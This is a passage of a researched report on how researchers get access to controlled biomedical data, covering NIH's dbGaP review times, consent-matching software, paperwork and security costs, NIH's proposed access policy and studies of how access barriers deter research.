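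Some universities add forms of their own. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, must submit one, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, every time they need a signing official's signature. According to the form, those whose computers do not yet meet the security rules may want to wait before filing it.

Collaboration multiplies these steps. Jessie Tenenbaum of Duke University told NIH that every institution in a consortium had to get its own ethics approval or exemption, file its own request and involve its own official, even though all were analysing the same dataset. Several months after Duke's own work with the data, none of its partners had access. dbGaP's new application system should remove some of this repetition by letting outside collaborators join a single request.

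### How long committees take

Waiting times differ greatly even within NIH. A researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital told NIH in 2017 that several committees handled requests in one to three business days, while the National Cancer Institute's committee had recently been taking two months. Its charter committed it to 21 business days. Renewals took as long as new requests, so a researcher who already had the data could spend two months of each one-year approval waiting for the next. This is one person's account, but Harvard also reported waits of a couple of months or more for some requests.

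Harvard's worst cases were requests that waited for months and then failed because of a missing document, such as an updated ethics letter, so the applicant had to start again. Cathy Laurie of the University of Washington, an experienced user, found that committee review was generally quick unless the application was missing something. Laurie and Harvard both suggested using software to check requests for missing items before the committee sees them. This would save time without changing what the committee decides.

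Average times can leave out the slowest cases. Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) gives researchers access to 42 long-running health studies, called cohorts, most of which decide for themselves who may use their data. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (Bauermeister, Orton and colleagues, 2020) reported that the cohorts' committees took a median of 28 days and a mean of 40. The mean is higher because some requests took much longer than most.

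The true wait was probably longer than the 40-day mean. DPUK closes a request if the committee or the applicant has not responded within 200 days, and it had closed 78 of 377 requests this way by January 2019. The mean cannot count all 78 as 200-day waits, because they would bring the average across the 377 requests to 41 days even if every other request had taken no time. If the 270 requests that had received a decision took 40 days on average, adding the 78 at 200 days each would raise the mean to about 76 days. Applicants caused some of these delays, so the committees' share of the wait was less than 76 days.

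A project that needs several datasets has to wait for the slowest committee. DPUK received 579 requests from 160 proposals, an average of about 3.6 per proposal. If a proposal needs four cohorts, and each cohort's committee independently has an even chance of deciding within the 28-day target, the chance that all four do so is one in 16. The real chance is likely higher, because a clear proposal would probably get quick answers from all four. Still, most researchers with large projects could wait well over 28 days even if every committee met the target half the time.

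Papers from 2025 and 2026 that tell readers how to request their data mostly give committee times of two to nine weeks. *Role of stem-like cells in chemotherapy resistance and relapse* gives 10 working days for a leukaemia dataset, and *Recurrent intra-tumour heterogeneity is a hallmark of metastatic prostate cancer* gives an average of 14 business days. *Multi-modal dissection of cell-type specific TDP-43 pathology in the motor cortex* gives 25 working days for a brain dataset. *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia* gives up to eight weeks for data from Solve-RD, a European project on rare diseases.

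The recent figures for dbGaP are similar. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* gives an expected response time of several weeks for NIH's committee. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives three to nine weeks for approval to use three cohorts, including the Framingham Heart Study. Most of these figures are estimates for prospective applicants, not measured averages, but they don't suggest that committees have become faster than GAIN's was in 2011.

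### Contracts and delivery

Approval may be followed by a longer negotiation. For clinical records at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* estimates four to six weeks for a first response and four to six months in total, including a data transfer agreement. Contracts also seem to have delayed access to clinical-trial data, which took one team an average of 270 days to obtain.

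Standard contracts can remove most of this stage. dbGaP applicants accept NIH's terms as part of the request, so there is usually nothing to negotiate after approval. At DPUK, 38 of the 42 cohorts accept the same legal agreement. Once the applicant has completed it, access typically follows within 24 hours if the data are already on the platform, or within two weeks if the cohort uploads data separately for each project.

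International requests can be much slower. Treehouse waited more than six months for data from a Canadian partner, compared with an average of two to three months for straightforward requests. The partner believed that the USA Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, prevented it from letting the team download the raw files, and the request needed new agreements and approval from Canada's finance ministry. According to Learned and colleagues, it takes five to six months on average to go from identifying a dataset to having it ready for research, including the time to download the files, work out what they contain and check their quality.

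Harvard told NIH that downloading a very large dataset such as The Cancer Genome Atlas could take several weeks or more. Working on the data holder's platform avoids the download but does not guarantee a shorter wait. Treehouse took 12 months to get access to childhood cancer data on a cloud platform run by St. Jude, an American children's hospital. The team had to adapt its software to the platform and negotiate the cost of running it there.

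Researchers who need data from several organisations still often wait many months for approval because each source may have its own committee, procedures and fees, according to *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*, a recent paper that draws on Dutch experience.

### Signing once for an institution

If sign-off takes longer than committee review, requiring fewer signatures may be the quickest way to shorten the wait. Most NIH cloud platforms follow dbGaP's procedure, which requires a new signature for each request. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains that All of Us, NIH's large health study, instead has the researcher's institution sign a single Data Use and Registration Agreement. Researchers must also follow a code of conduct. The first researcher at a university may have to wait for its lawyers to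 approve the agreement, but later ones should not.

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, has a similar arrangement in its Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software for handling data requests. A signing official can authorise a researcher in advance to submit requests, so the official doesn't have to repeat the same checks, according to the institute's *Broad Data Use Oversight System*. The idea comes from library cards. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* proposes using the card to confirm a researcher's identity and role, then checking each request separately against the consent terms.

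A library card, which the university signs once for each researcher, removes the university's check on each project. That check may be weak, as it was when Cleveland State approved Bryan Pesta's renewal. The card keeps a more useful check, which is confirming that the applicant works at the university. But the university must cancel the card promptly when a researcher leaves, because no later request for a signature will reveal the departure.

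A one-time signature also carries less risk at All of Us than it would at dbGaP, because All of Us keeps the data on its own platform.

### Matching requests to consent by software

Committees spend part of their time interpreting consent terms, which vary in wording from study to study. If a form bars "commercial use", for example, some committees exclude companies, while others allow companies but exclude commercial purposes by any applicant. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) replaces such wording with standard terms that people and computers can read. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 terms of two kinds: permissions, which state what research is allowed, such as any research, health research or research on a named disease, and modifiers, which add conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

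The permissions form a hierarchy, which lets software compare a request with a dataset. Research on a particular disease is a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. If the sickle cell investigator codes the project as research on that disease, the software will match it to datasets that allow sickle cell research, health research or any research, but not to a dataset reserved for heart disease. The software then checks the modifiers. Researchers can run the same search before applying, so they can avoid spending weeks on a request that the committee would have to refuse.

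Data holders had applied DUO terms to more than 200,000 datasets by February 2021, but the total overstates how widely they used DUO. A Japanese biobank network accounted for 203,900 of the datasets because it counted each sample as one. The other data holders had applied the terms to about 2,500.

Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, compared 3,575 dbGaP data use limitations with DUO and found that DUO could express 93% of them. About 1,400 allowed general research, so almost any genuine study would qualify. Another 3% matched only partly, often because they covered both a disease and a broader idea such as "brain health". The rest included areas without a matching disease term, such as ageing or smoking.

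DUOS, the Broad Institute's software, uses these codes to suggest whether a committee should approve a request. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) tested it on datasets held by the institute. The researchers could code 118 of 123 data use limitations and all 52 research proposals, and every decision the software made matched the committee's. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, reported 51 matching decisions out of 51, probably from the same test.

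Perfect agreement in 51 cases is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out errors. If the software and the committee disagreed on 5.7% of all requests, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no disagreement in a sample of 51. At NIH's 2023 volume of 47,200 requests, that rate would produce about 2,700 disagreements a year. The result is also stronger evidence if the committee refused some of the 51 requests, because if it approved them all, a program that approved everything would have matched it perfectly.

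How much time the software saves depends on how long the committee takes to decide. Instant decisions would have saved a GAIN applicant in 2011 about eight days out of a wait that probably lasted months. At the National Cancer Institute in 2017, they could have saved two months. The saving will be smaller if the software only makes a suggestion, because the request still waits for the committee. DUOS also updates access permissions automatically once a committee approves a request, according to Terra's *Streamlining Data Access*.

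NIH has also simplified review without automating it. A notice at the European Genome-phenome Archive describes a procedure that let researchers use one application to request NIH datasets open to general research. One central committee reviewed the application, so researchers did not have to wait for the slowest of several committees.

### What human reviewers add

If software and a committee always agree on whether a project fits the consent terms, having a person repeat the check only adds delay. Human review is then worthwhile only if it catches something the check leaves out.

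One possibility is that the codes don't match the actual project. In DUOS, researchers choose the terms that describe their own request, and the software assumes they are correct. A person can read the full proposal and notice that a supposed heart disease study is about something else. Such a reading should catch careless mistakes and poorly disguised projects, but it is less useful against a consistent false proposal such as Pesta's first request, in which the codes and the text would have agreed.

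Committees may also check things that consent codes do not cover. These include whether the researcher is qualified and whether the project has the ethics approvals it needs, according to Rahimzadeh and colleagues. Software can do much of this too, by checking an institutional login or a list of required documents. Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest reserving human review for harder cases, such as applicants without an institution or research that could harm a community.

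Committee members interviewed in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* want to keep a larger role, and they unanimously rejected full automation. Some doubted that software could judge the ethical and cultural context of sensitive research, and one said their committee included community members partly for this reason. Some also ask applicants to clarify their purpose or justify their need for particular data. These are plausible benefits of human review, but the interviews do not show how often such questions change a decision, and committee members have an interest in defending their own work.

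In the Broad Institute's test, software that did not consider the wider context of 51 requests made the same decision as the committee on every one. If the committee did consider that context, this suggests it rarely changes the result for ordinary requests. But a test of 51 requests could easily miss a rare and serious case. If human judgement prevented harm in one request out of 1,000, a test of that size would have a 95% chance of including no example, yet at NIH's 2023 volume that judgement would matter about 47 times a year.

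Human reviewers make mistakes too, such as NIH's accidental approvals. Consistent software should make fewer of these mistakes, although it can have other faults. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, an international survey of committee members, 86% saw better record-keeping as a benefit of software and 63% mentioned faster processing. Good records would make both human and software errors easier to find.

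In 2023, Lawson, Ghanaim and their co-authors proposed automating requests gradually, beginning with datasets open to general research. That is a sensible place to start, because almost any research purpose fits those terms and a committee has little to interpret. A data holder could let the software approve these requests at once and have people review a random sample afterwards. If the reviewers kept finding projects that they would have refused, the holder could send similar requests back to a committee. This approach would be safest where the data stay on the holder's platform.

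## What access costs in paperwork, security and staff

NIH (2026) estimates that one request for dbGaP data takes 108 minutes of paperwork. The investigator spends 45 minutes on the application and the signing official spends 30. A year later, renewing or closing the project takes the investigator another 15 minutes and the official another 18. At the average wages NIH uses, about $49 an hour for life scientists and $60 for university administrators, this time is worth about $97.

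Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, San Diego, told NIH (2026) that a computer system secure enough to hold the data there would cost about $100,000 to set up and $80,000 a year to run. Many projects could share such a system, so the cost per project depends heavily on the size of the institution.

### Why NIH's estimate fell by 94%

NIH estimates that the paperwork takes 9,784 hours a year across all users, worth about $524,000. About 1,700 of those hours are for submitting data to dbGaP, and the rest are for getting access. The previous estimate, from 2022, was 158,776 hours, and the one before that, from NIH (2019), was 5,850.

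| | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators requesting data each year | 1,500 | 3,900 | 1,123 |
| Requests per investigator | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Hours per request, including renewal or close-out | 1.8 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Total hours, including data submission | 5,850 | 158,776 | 9,784 |
| Value of that time | $267,000 | $7.8 million | $524,000 |
| Cost to the government | $5.0 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

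Part of the drop since 2022 comes from the lower numbers of investigators and requests, which probably reflect a change in what NIH counts. NIH also cut its estimate of the time per request by more than half, but doesn't mention this as a reason for the drop. In 2022 it allowed an hour for every form, for both the investigator and the official. The same allowance in 2026 would have given a total of about 19,700 hours, twice the published figure.

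The forms probably did not become much quicker to complete. NIH's time estimates for 2026 are identical to those from 2019, although dbGaP has since added security questions and built a new application system. In 2022 NIH wrote that its changes to the forms would not affect the burden, yet it raised the estimated time for each one. Most of the fall in estimated burden therefore probably comes from NIH's assumptions and counting, not from researchers spending less time on the forms.

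The form times come from simulations, not records of real applications. In 2019 NIH said the 45 minutes covered finding suitable datasets, writing the research use statement and filling in the form. That might be enough for an experienced user who already knows which dataset to request, but it would not have been enough for the childhood cancer team at Santa Cruz, who waited months for a dataset that turned out to be the wrong one.

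NIH invited comments on the estimate in July 2025 and received none. Researchers may have found the estimate reasonable, or they may not read notices about federal paperwork.

The new system should still save some effort. Investigators can use a simpler renewal process if their project hasn't changed. Signing officials can pass an application to a colleague, which should help with Harvard's complaint that requests stalled when the named official was away.

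### The cost of running dbGaP and its committees

NIH puts the government's cost for 2026 at $7,532,596, about 14 times the value it places on everyone else's time. That total is the same as in 2022, but the items listed for 2026 add up to only about $5.9 million. NIH may have updated the items without updating the total.

The listed costs are for software developers, content specialists, managers and computers. They don't include the members of the data access committees, who are federal employees, so the figure appears to leave out the cost of deciding on requests.

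The staff time needed to review requests is hard to estimate because NIH's request counts differ so much. If three committee members each spend half an hour on a request, the 4,430 requests a year in the 2026 estimate would take about 6,600 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. The 47,200 requests that NIH reported for 2023 would take about 70,800 hours, or 39 full-time staff. Even if the larger count includes many quick renewals, the published figures are too far apart to use for planning the committees' staffing.

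### What the estimate leaves out

NIH told the public in March 2026 that respondents had no costs other than their time. NIH counts only the time of investigators and signing officials, and leaves out the IT director, the ethics board and the university's lawyers. If the people left out spent a combined five hours on each request, they would add about 22,000 hours a year, more than twice NIH's total.

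The estimate also puts the cost of secure computing at zero, even though the investigator and the official must both confirm on the form that they follow the security rules. An honest applicant therefore cannot submit the form without paying for compliance. Leaving out that cost is partly reasonable, since the filing is about paperwork and the security rules come from a separate policy.

### The security standard

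The rules are based on NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US government's standards agency. The requirements include controlling who can enter a building, screening staff and responding to security breaches. The standard protects sensitive but unclassified government information held by outside organisations, and universities with defence contracts already know it well.

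To comply, an institution must document its systems in a security plan, put the 110 controls in place, assess itself regularly and write a plan for closing any gaps it finds. NIH announced an update to its security rules for genomic data in July 2024, and dbGaP added the new confirmations to its application on 17 January 2025. Applicants who use a commercial cloud must confirm that the provider meets the standard too.

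The stronger security standard addresses security breaches, which made up seven of NIH's 40 confirmed violations. It does little about most of the other 33, and NIH still relies on institutions to report their own compliance honestly.

### Paused access and new bills

Wake Forest University's medical researchers lost access to dbGaP and other controlled repositories in October 2025 because the university had not finished upgrading its systems. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), outside contractors and more than 25 internal teams were working through the 110 controls. The university hoped to finish by January 2026 and promised to finish by the end of March, a pause of roughly three to five months.

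The pause affected people whose projects NIH had already approved as well as those who wanted to apply. It was unrelated to anyone's research or conduct.

Starting with its sixth data release, the ABCD Study, whose data Bryan Pesta's group misused, required the same standard or an equivalent. The researchers who run the study told NIH that the change came with little warning and caused users significant disruption. They also objected that institutions could interpret "equivalent" differently. A strict university might block a project that a more relaxed one would allow with the same equipment.

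Tapert, who helps lead the ABCD Study, said that setting up a compliant system typically takes 8 to 12 months. Most committees decide on applications much faster. A postdoctoral fellow on a two-year contract could spend up to half of it waiting for the university to be ready to sign the application.

The ABCD researchers estimated the cost of compliance at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per institution. This is higher than Tapert's quote, perhaps because it covers all the computers an institution uses for biomedical research rather than one closed system. They gave no breakdown and were arguing against an extension of the rules, so the upper end of the range warrants some caution. Tapert's figure is more specific but comes from a single campus.

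Paperwork costs little compared with even the lower figure. Tapert's system would cost about $500,000 over five years, or $100,000 a year. Six universities with similar systems would together spend more each year than NIH's estimate for all the paperwork in the country.

Researchers with existing grants wrote their budgets before the requirement existed. The ABCD group described three options for them: take money from the research, ask NIH for more, or give up the data. If the data are central to the project, giving them up could make the grant impossible to carry out.

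### NIH's plan to control more data

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy that would extend these burdens well beyond genomics. NIH-funded researchers would have to put 11 types of human data under controlled access. These include genomic data, related measurements of proteins and gene activity, personal health and financial data, precise locations, individual results from clinical trials, and images of the face or head.

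Researchers could still share such data openly if participants had explicitly agreed to sharing without controls and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if federal law or an international agreement called for it. Data they had already shared would need a risk assessment but would not have to move behind controls.

NIH gave security and consistency as its main reasons for the proposal. A Justice Department rule of January 2025 restricts the transfer of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern. Congress had also told NIH to consider national security in its genomic policies, and GAO had recommended closer monitoring of users. The proposal would stop NIH's institutes from adding their own requirements to the genomic policy, as they can now.

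Some of the accompanying changes would reduce work. For example, the genomic policy would no longer cover data from non-human sources, and universities could let offices other than an ethics board approve data submissions.

The proposal had supporters. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, saw it as part of a wider effort to keep American genetic data from China. FDD (2026) credited NIH with steadily working to stop foreign adversaries from exploiting its repositories. Cure MAPT FTD, a patient group for an inherited dementia, told NIH it favoured controlled access but wanted an efficient process. The University of Colorado Boulder backed stronger protection and asked NIH to explain how it would audit users and punish violations.

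### Objections to the draft

NIH published 142 comments in April 2026, but some commenters reused long passages from each other, so there were fewer than 142 independent opinions. Much of the criticism was about how many studies the policy would cover. The ABCD researchers pointed out that "personal health data" includes height, weight and exercise habits, so the policy could apply to nearly all NIH-funded research on people. A community survey of blood pressure might need the same security as a collection of whole genomes.

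Washington University in St. Louis argued that NIH had borrowed the Justice Department's data types without its thresholds. The Justice Department's rule applies only above a set quantity of data, whereas NIH's draft would apply to a study of a handful of people. The university has a good point about small, isolated studies, but thresholds have a weakness because someone could combine many small datasets into a large one. NIH did ask whether it should set minimum numbers of measurements for some data types.

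The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) added that the Justice Department exempts federally funded research altogether, and APLU wanted NIH to do the same. The exemption shows that the department did not want its rule to hinder health research, but such research may still need protection, and NIH can still set its own limits.

Neuroscientists objected to proposed NIH controls on brain scans that have already had the face removed. Most open repositories for such data grant access as soon as users accept the terms of use, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* (2026). Brian Keane of the University of Rochester cited a study which found that software could match less than 1% of these scans to a person in realistically large populations. Anita Jwa, one of the study's three authors, works on OpenNeuro, an open repository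 that the policy would affect.

A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100 people in a study of 10,000. But an attacker would first need photographs to compare with the scans, and might learn little that was harmful. The case for lighter controls is stronger for these scans than for genomes, because removing a name or a face doesn't make a genome anonymous.

Washington University also expected much more legal work. Many repositories let researchers accept standard terms with a click, and the university thought the draft would replace this with formal agreements. It also read the draft as requiring repositories to check who owns each organisation that requests data, because the Justice Department's rule covers any organisation at least half owned from a country of concern. Most universities have no staff who can check ownership.

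The ban on sharing with those countries could also stop some trials. The university described a Chinese company that supplies an experimental drug free to American patients and needs the trial data in return. The university asked NIH to create a way to approve exceptions for such cases.

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), a coalition of 20 scientific societies, warned in its *Response to Request for Information on Draft NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026) that many independent repositories would fail to meet the new rules, which would push more data towards NIH. FASEB doubted that NIH's repositories could handle the extra data and asked for money to expand storage and review more access requests. Without that money, the committees that review requests could become slower even for data they already control.

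FASEB also suggested merging some repositories to reduce paperwork and mistakes. NIH already lets repositories that cannot meet its 2025 standards move their data to one that can.

### Which institutions can afford it

A secure system costs about the same whether one project uses it or many do. If it cost $100,000 a year, a university with 100 projects would pay $1,000 per project, while a college with one project would pay all of it for that project. The college might reasonably decide that the data are not worth the cost, even if its researcher is trustworthy.

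For large universities, the total is modest compared with what they spend on research. APLU's members, more than 240 universities and related organisations, carry out about $70 billion of research a year, an average of roughly $290 million each. A $100,000 system would add 0.03% to that average, and a $1 million system would add 0.3%. Members differ widely in how much research they do, and money for one project cannot always pay for another project's computers. Still, the figures suggest that most major research universities could comply if they had time to plan and someone agreed to pay.

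Time may be the harder problem for them. Wake Forest had dozens of teams to call on and still had to cut off its researchers' access. The ABCD group asked NIH to give users at least two to three years to comply with new security requirements, and to exempt active projects until their current grants end. That would avoid sudden interruptions but leave some data on weaker systems for longer.

Smaller institutions need a cheaper option as well as more time. APLU proposed security based on the federal rules for medical records, and a ban on access from countries of concern. This would suit universities with hospitals, which already follow those rules, but would help a small college less. Others wanted the level of security to depend on how easily someone could identify the participants. A college could then work with low-risk survey data on ordinary computers, though it would still need a secure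 system for genomes.

Tapert suggested that NIH host a shared system, or that one university run a system that researchers elsewhere could use. If 50 small institutions each built their own at $100,000 a year, they would spend $5 million a year. A shared system costing $1 million a year, ten times as much as Tapert's, would still save them $4 million. Researchers might face the same software and computing costs that the Santa Cruz team did on St. Jude's platform, but the data could stay in one place.

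## Researchers who never apply

An approval rate leaves out researchers who wanted the data but decided that applying was not worth the trouble. Suppose 200 researchers could make good use of a dataset, 100 of them apply, and the committee approves 78. The approval rate is 78%, but only 39% of the researchers who could have used the data get them. Approving every applicant would raise that share to 50%, while having all 200 researchers apply at the same approval rate would raise it to 78%.

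Nobody keeps a list of researchers who never applied, so their number has to be estimated from other evidence. A survey could ask everyone in a field whether they had considered requesting data and given up. The 2010 survey of genetic epidemiologists went to a suitable group, but its waiting times left out anyone who had given up. A repository could also count the applications that researchers start but never submit, though this would miss anyone who gave up before starting one.

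Another option is to measure how much use rises when access gets easier. Any rise among people who could have applied before roughly indicates how many the old procedure kept away. The best evidence of this kind comes from natural experiments, in which access becomes easier for some researchers and not others, for reasons that have little to do with their work.

### Complaints and interviews

Russ Altman of Stanford University, an experienced dbGaP user, told NIH in 2017 that the database had come to seem "write only", because data went in but rarely came out. Altman added that this was not literally true. But he said that requesting data had been arduous, partly because NIH had to respect agreements and old consent forms, and that the process had left students and postdocs "fatigued and discouraged".

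Ben Burkley, an official at the University of Florida, said he had dissuaded other people from using dbGaP after the university had to hire a specialist just to understand, decrypt and unpack the files. Anyone who took that advice would be missing from NIH's statistics. More lenient committees would not have persuaded them to apply, because Burkley's complaint was about handling the files after approval.

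Other users had milder complaints. Haixu Tang of Indiana University thought the initial application was okay and objected mainly to renewing it every year through the university administration.

These comments show that some people avoid dbGaP, but not how many. NIH received 43 comments, and people who avoid a database have little reason to respond to a consultation about how it works. Of the first ten commenters, only one had never used dbGaP, and that person was a member of the public taking part in a study.

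More recent interviews suggest that slow approval also puts people off clinical data. Waithira, Kestelyn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had worked with health data from low- and middle-income countries for *Data reuse in global health*. They strongly preferred datasets that anyone could download, and used clinical trial data and electronic health records less, partly because approval was complex and slow. An analyst at a US regulatory agency could not work with one trial dataset because clearance took too long. A senior epidemiologist in Vietnam said that getting some data would have been impossible without good personal relationships with the people who held them. A researcher without such contacts might reasonably decide not to ask for the data.

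Waithira and colleagues recruited people with experience of reusing data, so their sample leaves out anyone who had given up on it altogether. The interviewees also had reasons unrelated to approval for avoiding data. Many datasets came with little or no documentation, and one analyst spent 80% of a project's time cleaning the data before starting the analysis.

### A tenfold drop at every barrier

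In *Ten lessons for data sharing with a data commons*, Grossman (2023), who works on shared data platforms at the University of Chicago, offers the rule of thumb that every barrier cuts access by a factor of ten. Examples include making users register, putting data under controlled access, restricting how the data can be used through a licence, and requiring a signed agreement and committee approval instead of a click.

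The rule summarises about a decade of experience, and Grossman gives no measurements to support it. Taken literally, it implies that a dataset requiring registration, a signed agreement and a restrictive licence would keep only one potential user in 1,000, which is implausible. In practice the barriers deter many of the same people, because someone prepared to wait for a committee is unlikely to give up at a registration page. Many of those who leave at that page were probably only browsing, so losing 90% of visitors might mean losing a much smaller share of the research.

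An early comparison of open and controlled genomic data had the same problem. In 2011, Greenbaum and colleagues compared the International Cancer Genome Consortium's controlled data with the Personal Genome Project, in which volunteers deposit their own data for open use. Joly and colleagues, replying for the consortium, objected that this compared people who had viewed the Personal Genome Project's website with research projects that had permission to use the consortium's data. They also argued that the projects were too different to compare, since the consortium's data came from researchers studying cancer patients.

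The objection is a good one, because viewing a website takes seconds and each approved project had six or seven users on average. But by the consortium's own figures, its open portal had more than 8,300 unique visitors in about a year, while its access office had approved 123 users in almost two years, or one for every 67 visitors. Joly and colleagues pointed out that the visitors included journalists, curious scientists and the consortium's own staff, and that the portal offered many more open datasets than controlled ones.

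They suggested The Cancer Genome Atlas as a better guide, because it offered similar data at both levels. About 13% of the data that people requested from it was controlled, so people requested roughly seven times as much open data. This is fairly close to Grossman's factor of ten, but the match may be a coincidence, because many researchers need only the summary results that a project can release openly and would not have requested the individual genomes even if those had been open.

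### When a census data centre opens nearby

The most relevant natural experiment is the opening of secure centres where researchers use confidential US Census Bureau records. The network grew to 31 centres between 1994 and 2019, and for nearly all of that period researchers had to visit a centre or the bureau's headquarters to work with the data. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) followed 10,060 American economists who do empirical research. They compared economists before and after a centre opened at their university with similar economists who had no centre.

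A new centre does not change who is eligible or what reviewers look for. If more local researchers start using the data after it opens, most of the new users could probably have applied before but did not.

A local centre roughly doubled use of the data, adding about 0.006 papers a year per economist to the sample average of 0.005. For 1,000 economists, that means around 11 papers a year instead of five, which suggests that more than half of the possible papers go unwritten without a local centre. The number of economists with an approved project also rose, so the increase did not come only from existing users publishing more.

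Nagaraj and Tranchero found little sign that universities hosting a centre would have done more of this research anyway. Use of the data was not rising faster at those universities before their centres opened. When a centre opened often depended on a change of university leadership or one researcher's campaign, and the National Science Foundation, which helped fund the centres, wanted to spread them around the country. Stanford did not get one until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

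Economists with a local centre also published 18% more papers in leading journals, or 0.023 more a year on an average of 0.126. Only a minority of this increase came from using the data. Papers based on the centres' data increased by only about a quarter as much as leading papers did, and the effect shrank by only 21% to 25% when Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data. The rest seems to come from economists who learned about topics and methods from this research or from colleagues who did it. The 18% therefore does not show how much more a discouraged applicant would have published with access.

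A new centre saves researchers a journey, brings Census Bureau staff to the campus and makes the data better known. Universities that share the cost of a centre usually get free access for their researchers, while others typically pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year. The doubling reflects all of these changes.

The number of additional papers is also small. A department with 30 empirical economists would gain one paper based on the centres' data every five or six years. Even so, Nagaraj and Tranchero estimated that a centre, at up to $185,000 a year, was worth the money for a group of four or five universities.

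dbGaP does not require anyone to work in a secure room, so a similar change there might have a smaller effect. On the other hand, the economists who used census data before they had a local centre had already accepted a great deal of inconvenience. The result shows that many capable researchers stay away from a demanding procedure, but it would be a mistake to apply the same percentage to genomic data.

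### Satellite images, research mice and gene sequences

Prices and licences can keep researchers away too. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied images from Landsat, a US satellite programme that has recorded the Earth's surface since 1972. From 1985 a private operator charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. When the government took the programme back in 1995, it cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images free. The cost of six images, enough for a typical study of how places change, fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them and would share.

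The study divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left Landsat with many more good images of some blocks than of others. Easier access should have mattered most where there were more images. After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered blocks rose about threefold relative to the rest. Highly cited papers rose sixfold, from a very low starting point.

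As a check, Nagaraj and colleagues compared Landsat papers with other papers in earth and environmental science, and again found that Landsat research grew faster. But the price cut and the end of the sharing ban happened together, so the study cannot separate their effects. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially after the government put the images online at no charge in 2008.

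DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering research mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics who wanted these mice had to get costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. After DuPont reached agreements with NIH in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

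Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements to test the effect of easier access. They tracked citations to the papers that first described 2,171 engineered mice, comparing mice made by the two DuPont methods with mice that the agreements did not cover. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to work on a wider range of topics. In an earlier version of the study (2009), they reported that most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before.

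Citations are an imperfect measure, because a scientist can cite a paper without using the mouse it describes. Even so, the result is encouraging for data holders who need to keep some control. Researchers still had to complete a form after the agreements, but it took so little effort that many newcomers were willing.

Intellectual property restrictions on gene sequences similarly reduced both later research and the development of genetic tests, according to earlier work that Nagaraj and colleagues summarise in their Landsat study. They also cite research suggesting that access alone may not be enough, because scientists need experience and resources to turn it into publications.

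In all these studies, easier access brought in people who had stayed away, and the comparison groups make this evidence much more convincing than testimony or a rule of thumb. But the obstacles were prices, licences and bans on sharing, not a committee protecting participants' privacy. NIH's draft policy could provide a closer test, because it would control access to new data but not to data that researchers had already shared openly. Researchers could then compare how often people use older and newer datasets of the same kind, allowing for the shorter time the newer ones have been available.

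### Who stays away

Confidential census data are used mostly by established economists. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) identified 589 papers based on these data among 91,570 economics papers published from 1991 to 2019. Of the census papers, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 38% of the others. The difference remained after accounting for research field, number of authors and the authors' seniority.

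The census papers were also somewhat more likely to have an author from a top-ten economics department (about 42%, compared with 35% of other papers). These figures cover people who applied, got approval and published, so they do not show at which stage the others dropped out. But one administrator told the researchers that an hour's commute was enough to stop someone from applying.

Having to visit a centre to use its data is a greater burden for researchers without funding. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that use of the centres' data fell by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre, and that most users more than five miles away had outside funding. An economist with a grant can hire an assistant, get them cleared to use the data, and send them to the centre, while a researcher without a grant has to go in person.

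Landsat research followed a similar pattern. After 1995, most of the growth in papers came from outside the world's top 50 universities and from outside rich countries. Teams with no earlier Landsat user introduced 3,982 new study locations, about twice as many as teams that included one. This was partly because they wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new location. For example, a Chinese study examined a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might never have chosen. Barriers that keep out a particular group of researchers may therefore also leave the questions that interest them unanswered.

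Having to request data does not always deter early-career researchers. They made most of the requests to BioLINCC, a repository run by NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, according to a survey cited by AlRyalat, El Khatib and colleagues (2021) in *The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute data*. Existing data is attractive to researchers who cannot afford to run a trial. The census centres may deter the same people because they require a background check and regular visits as well as an application. The country pattern was less encouraging, since 85% of the BioLINCC papers in a major citation index had an American author, though this is partly because the data are American.

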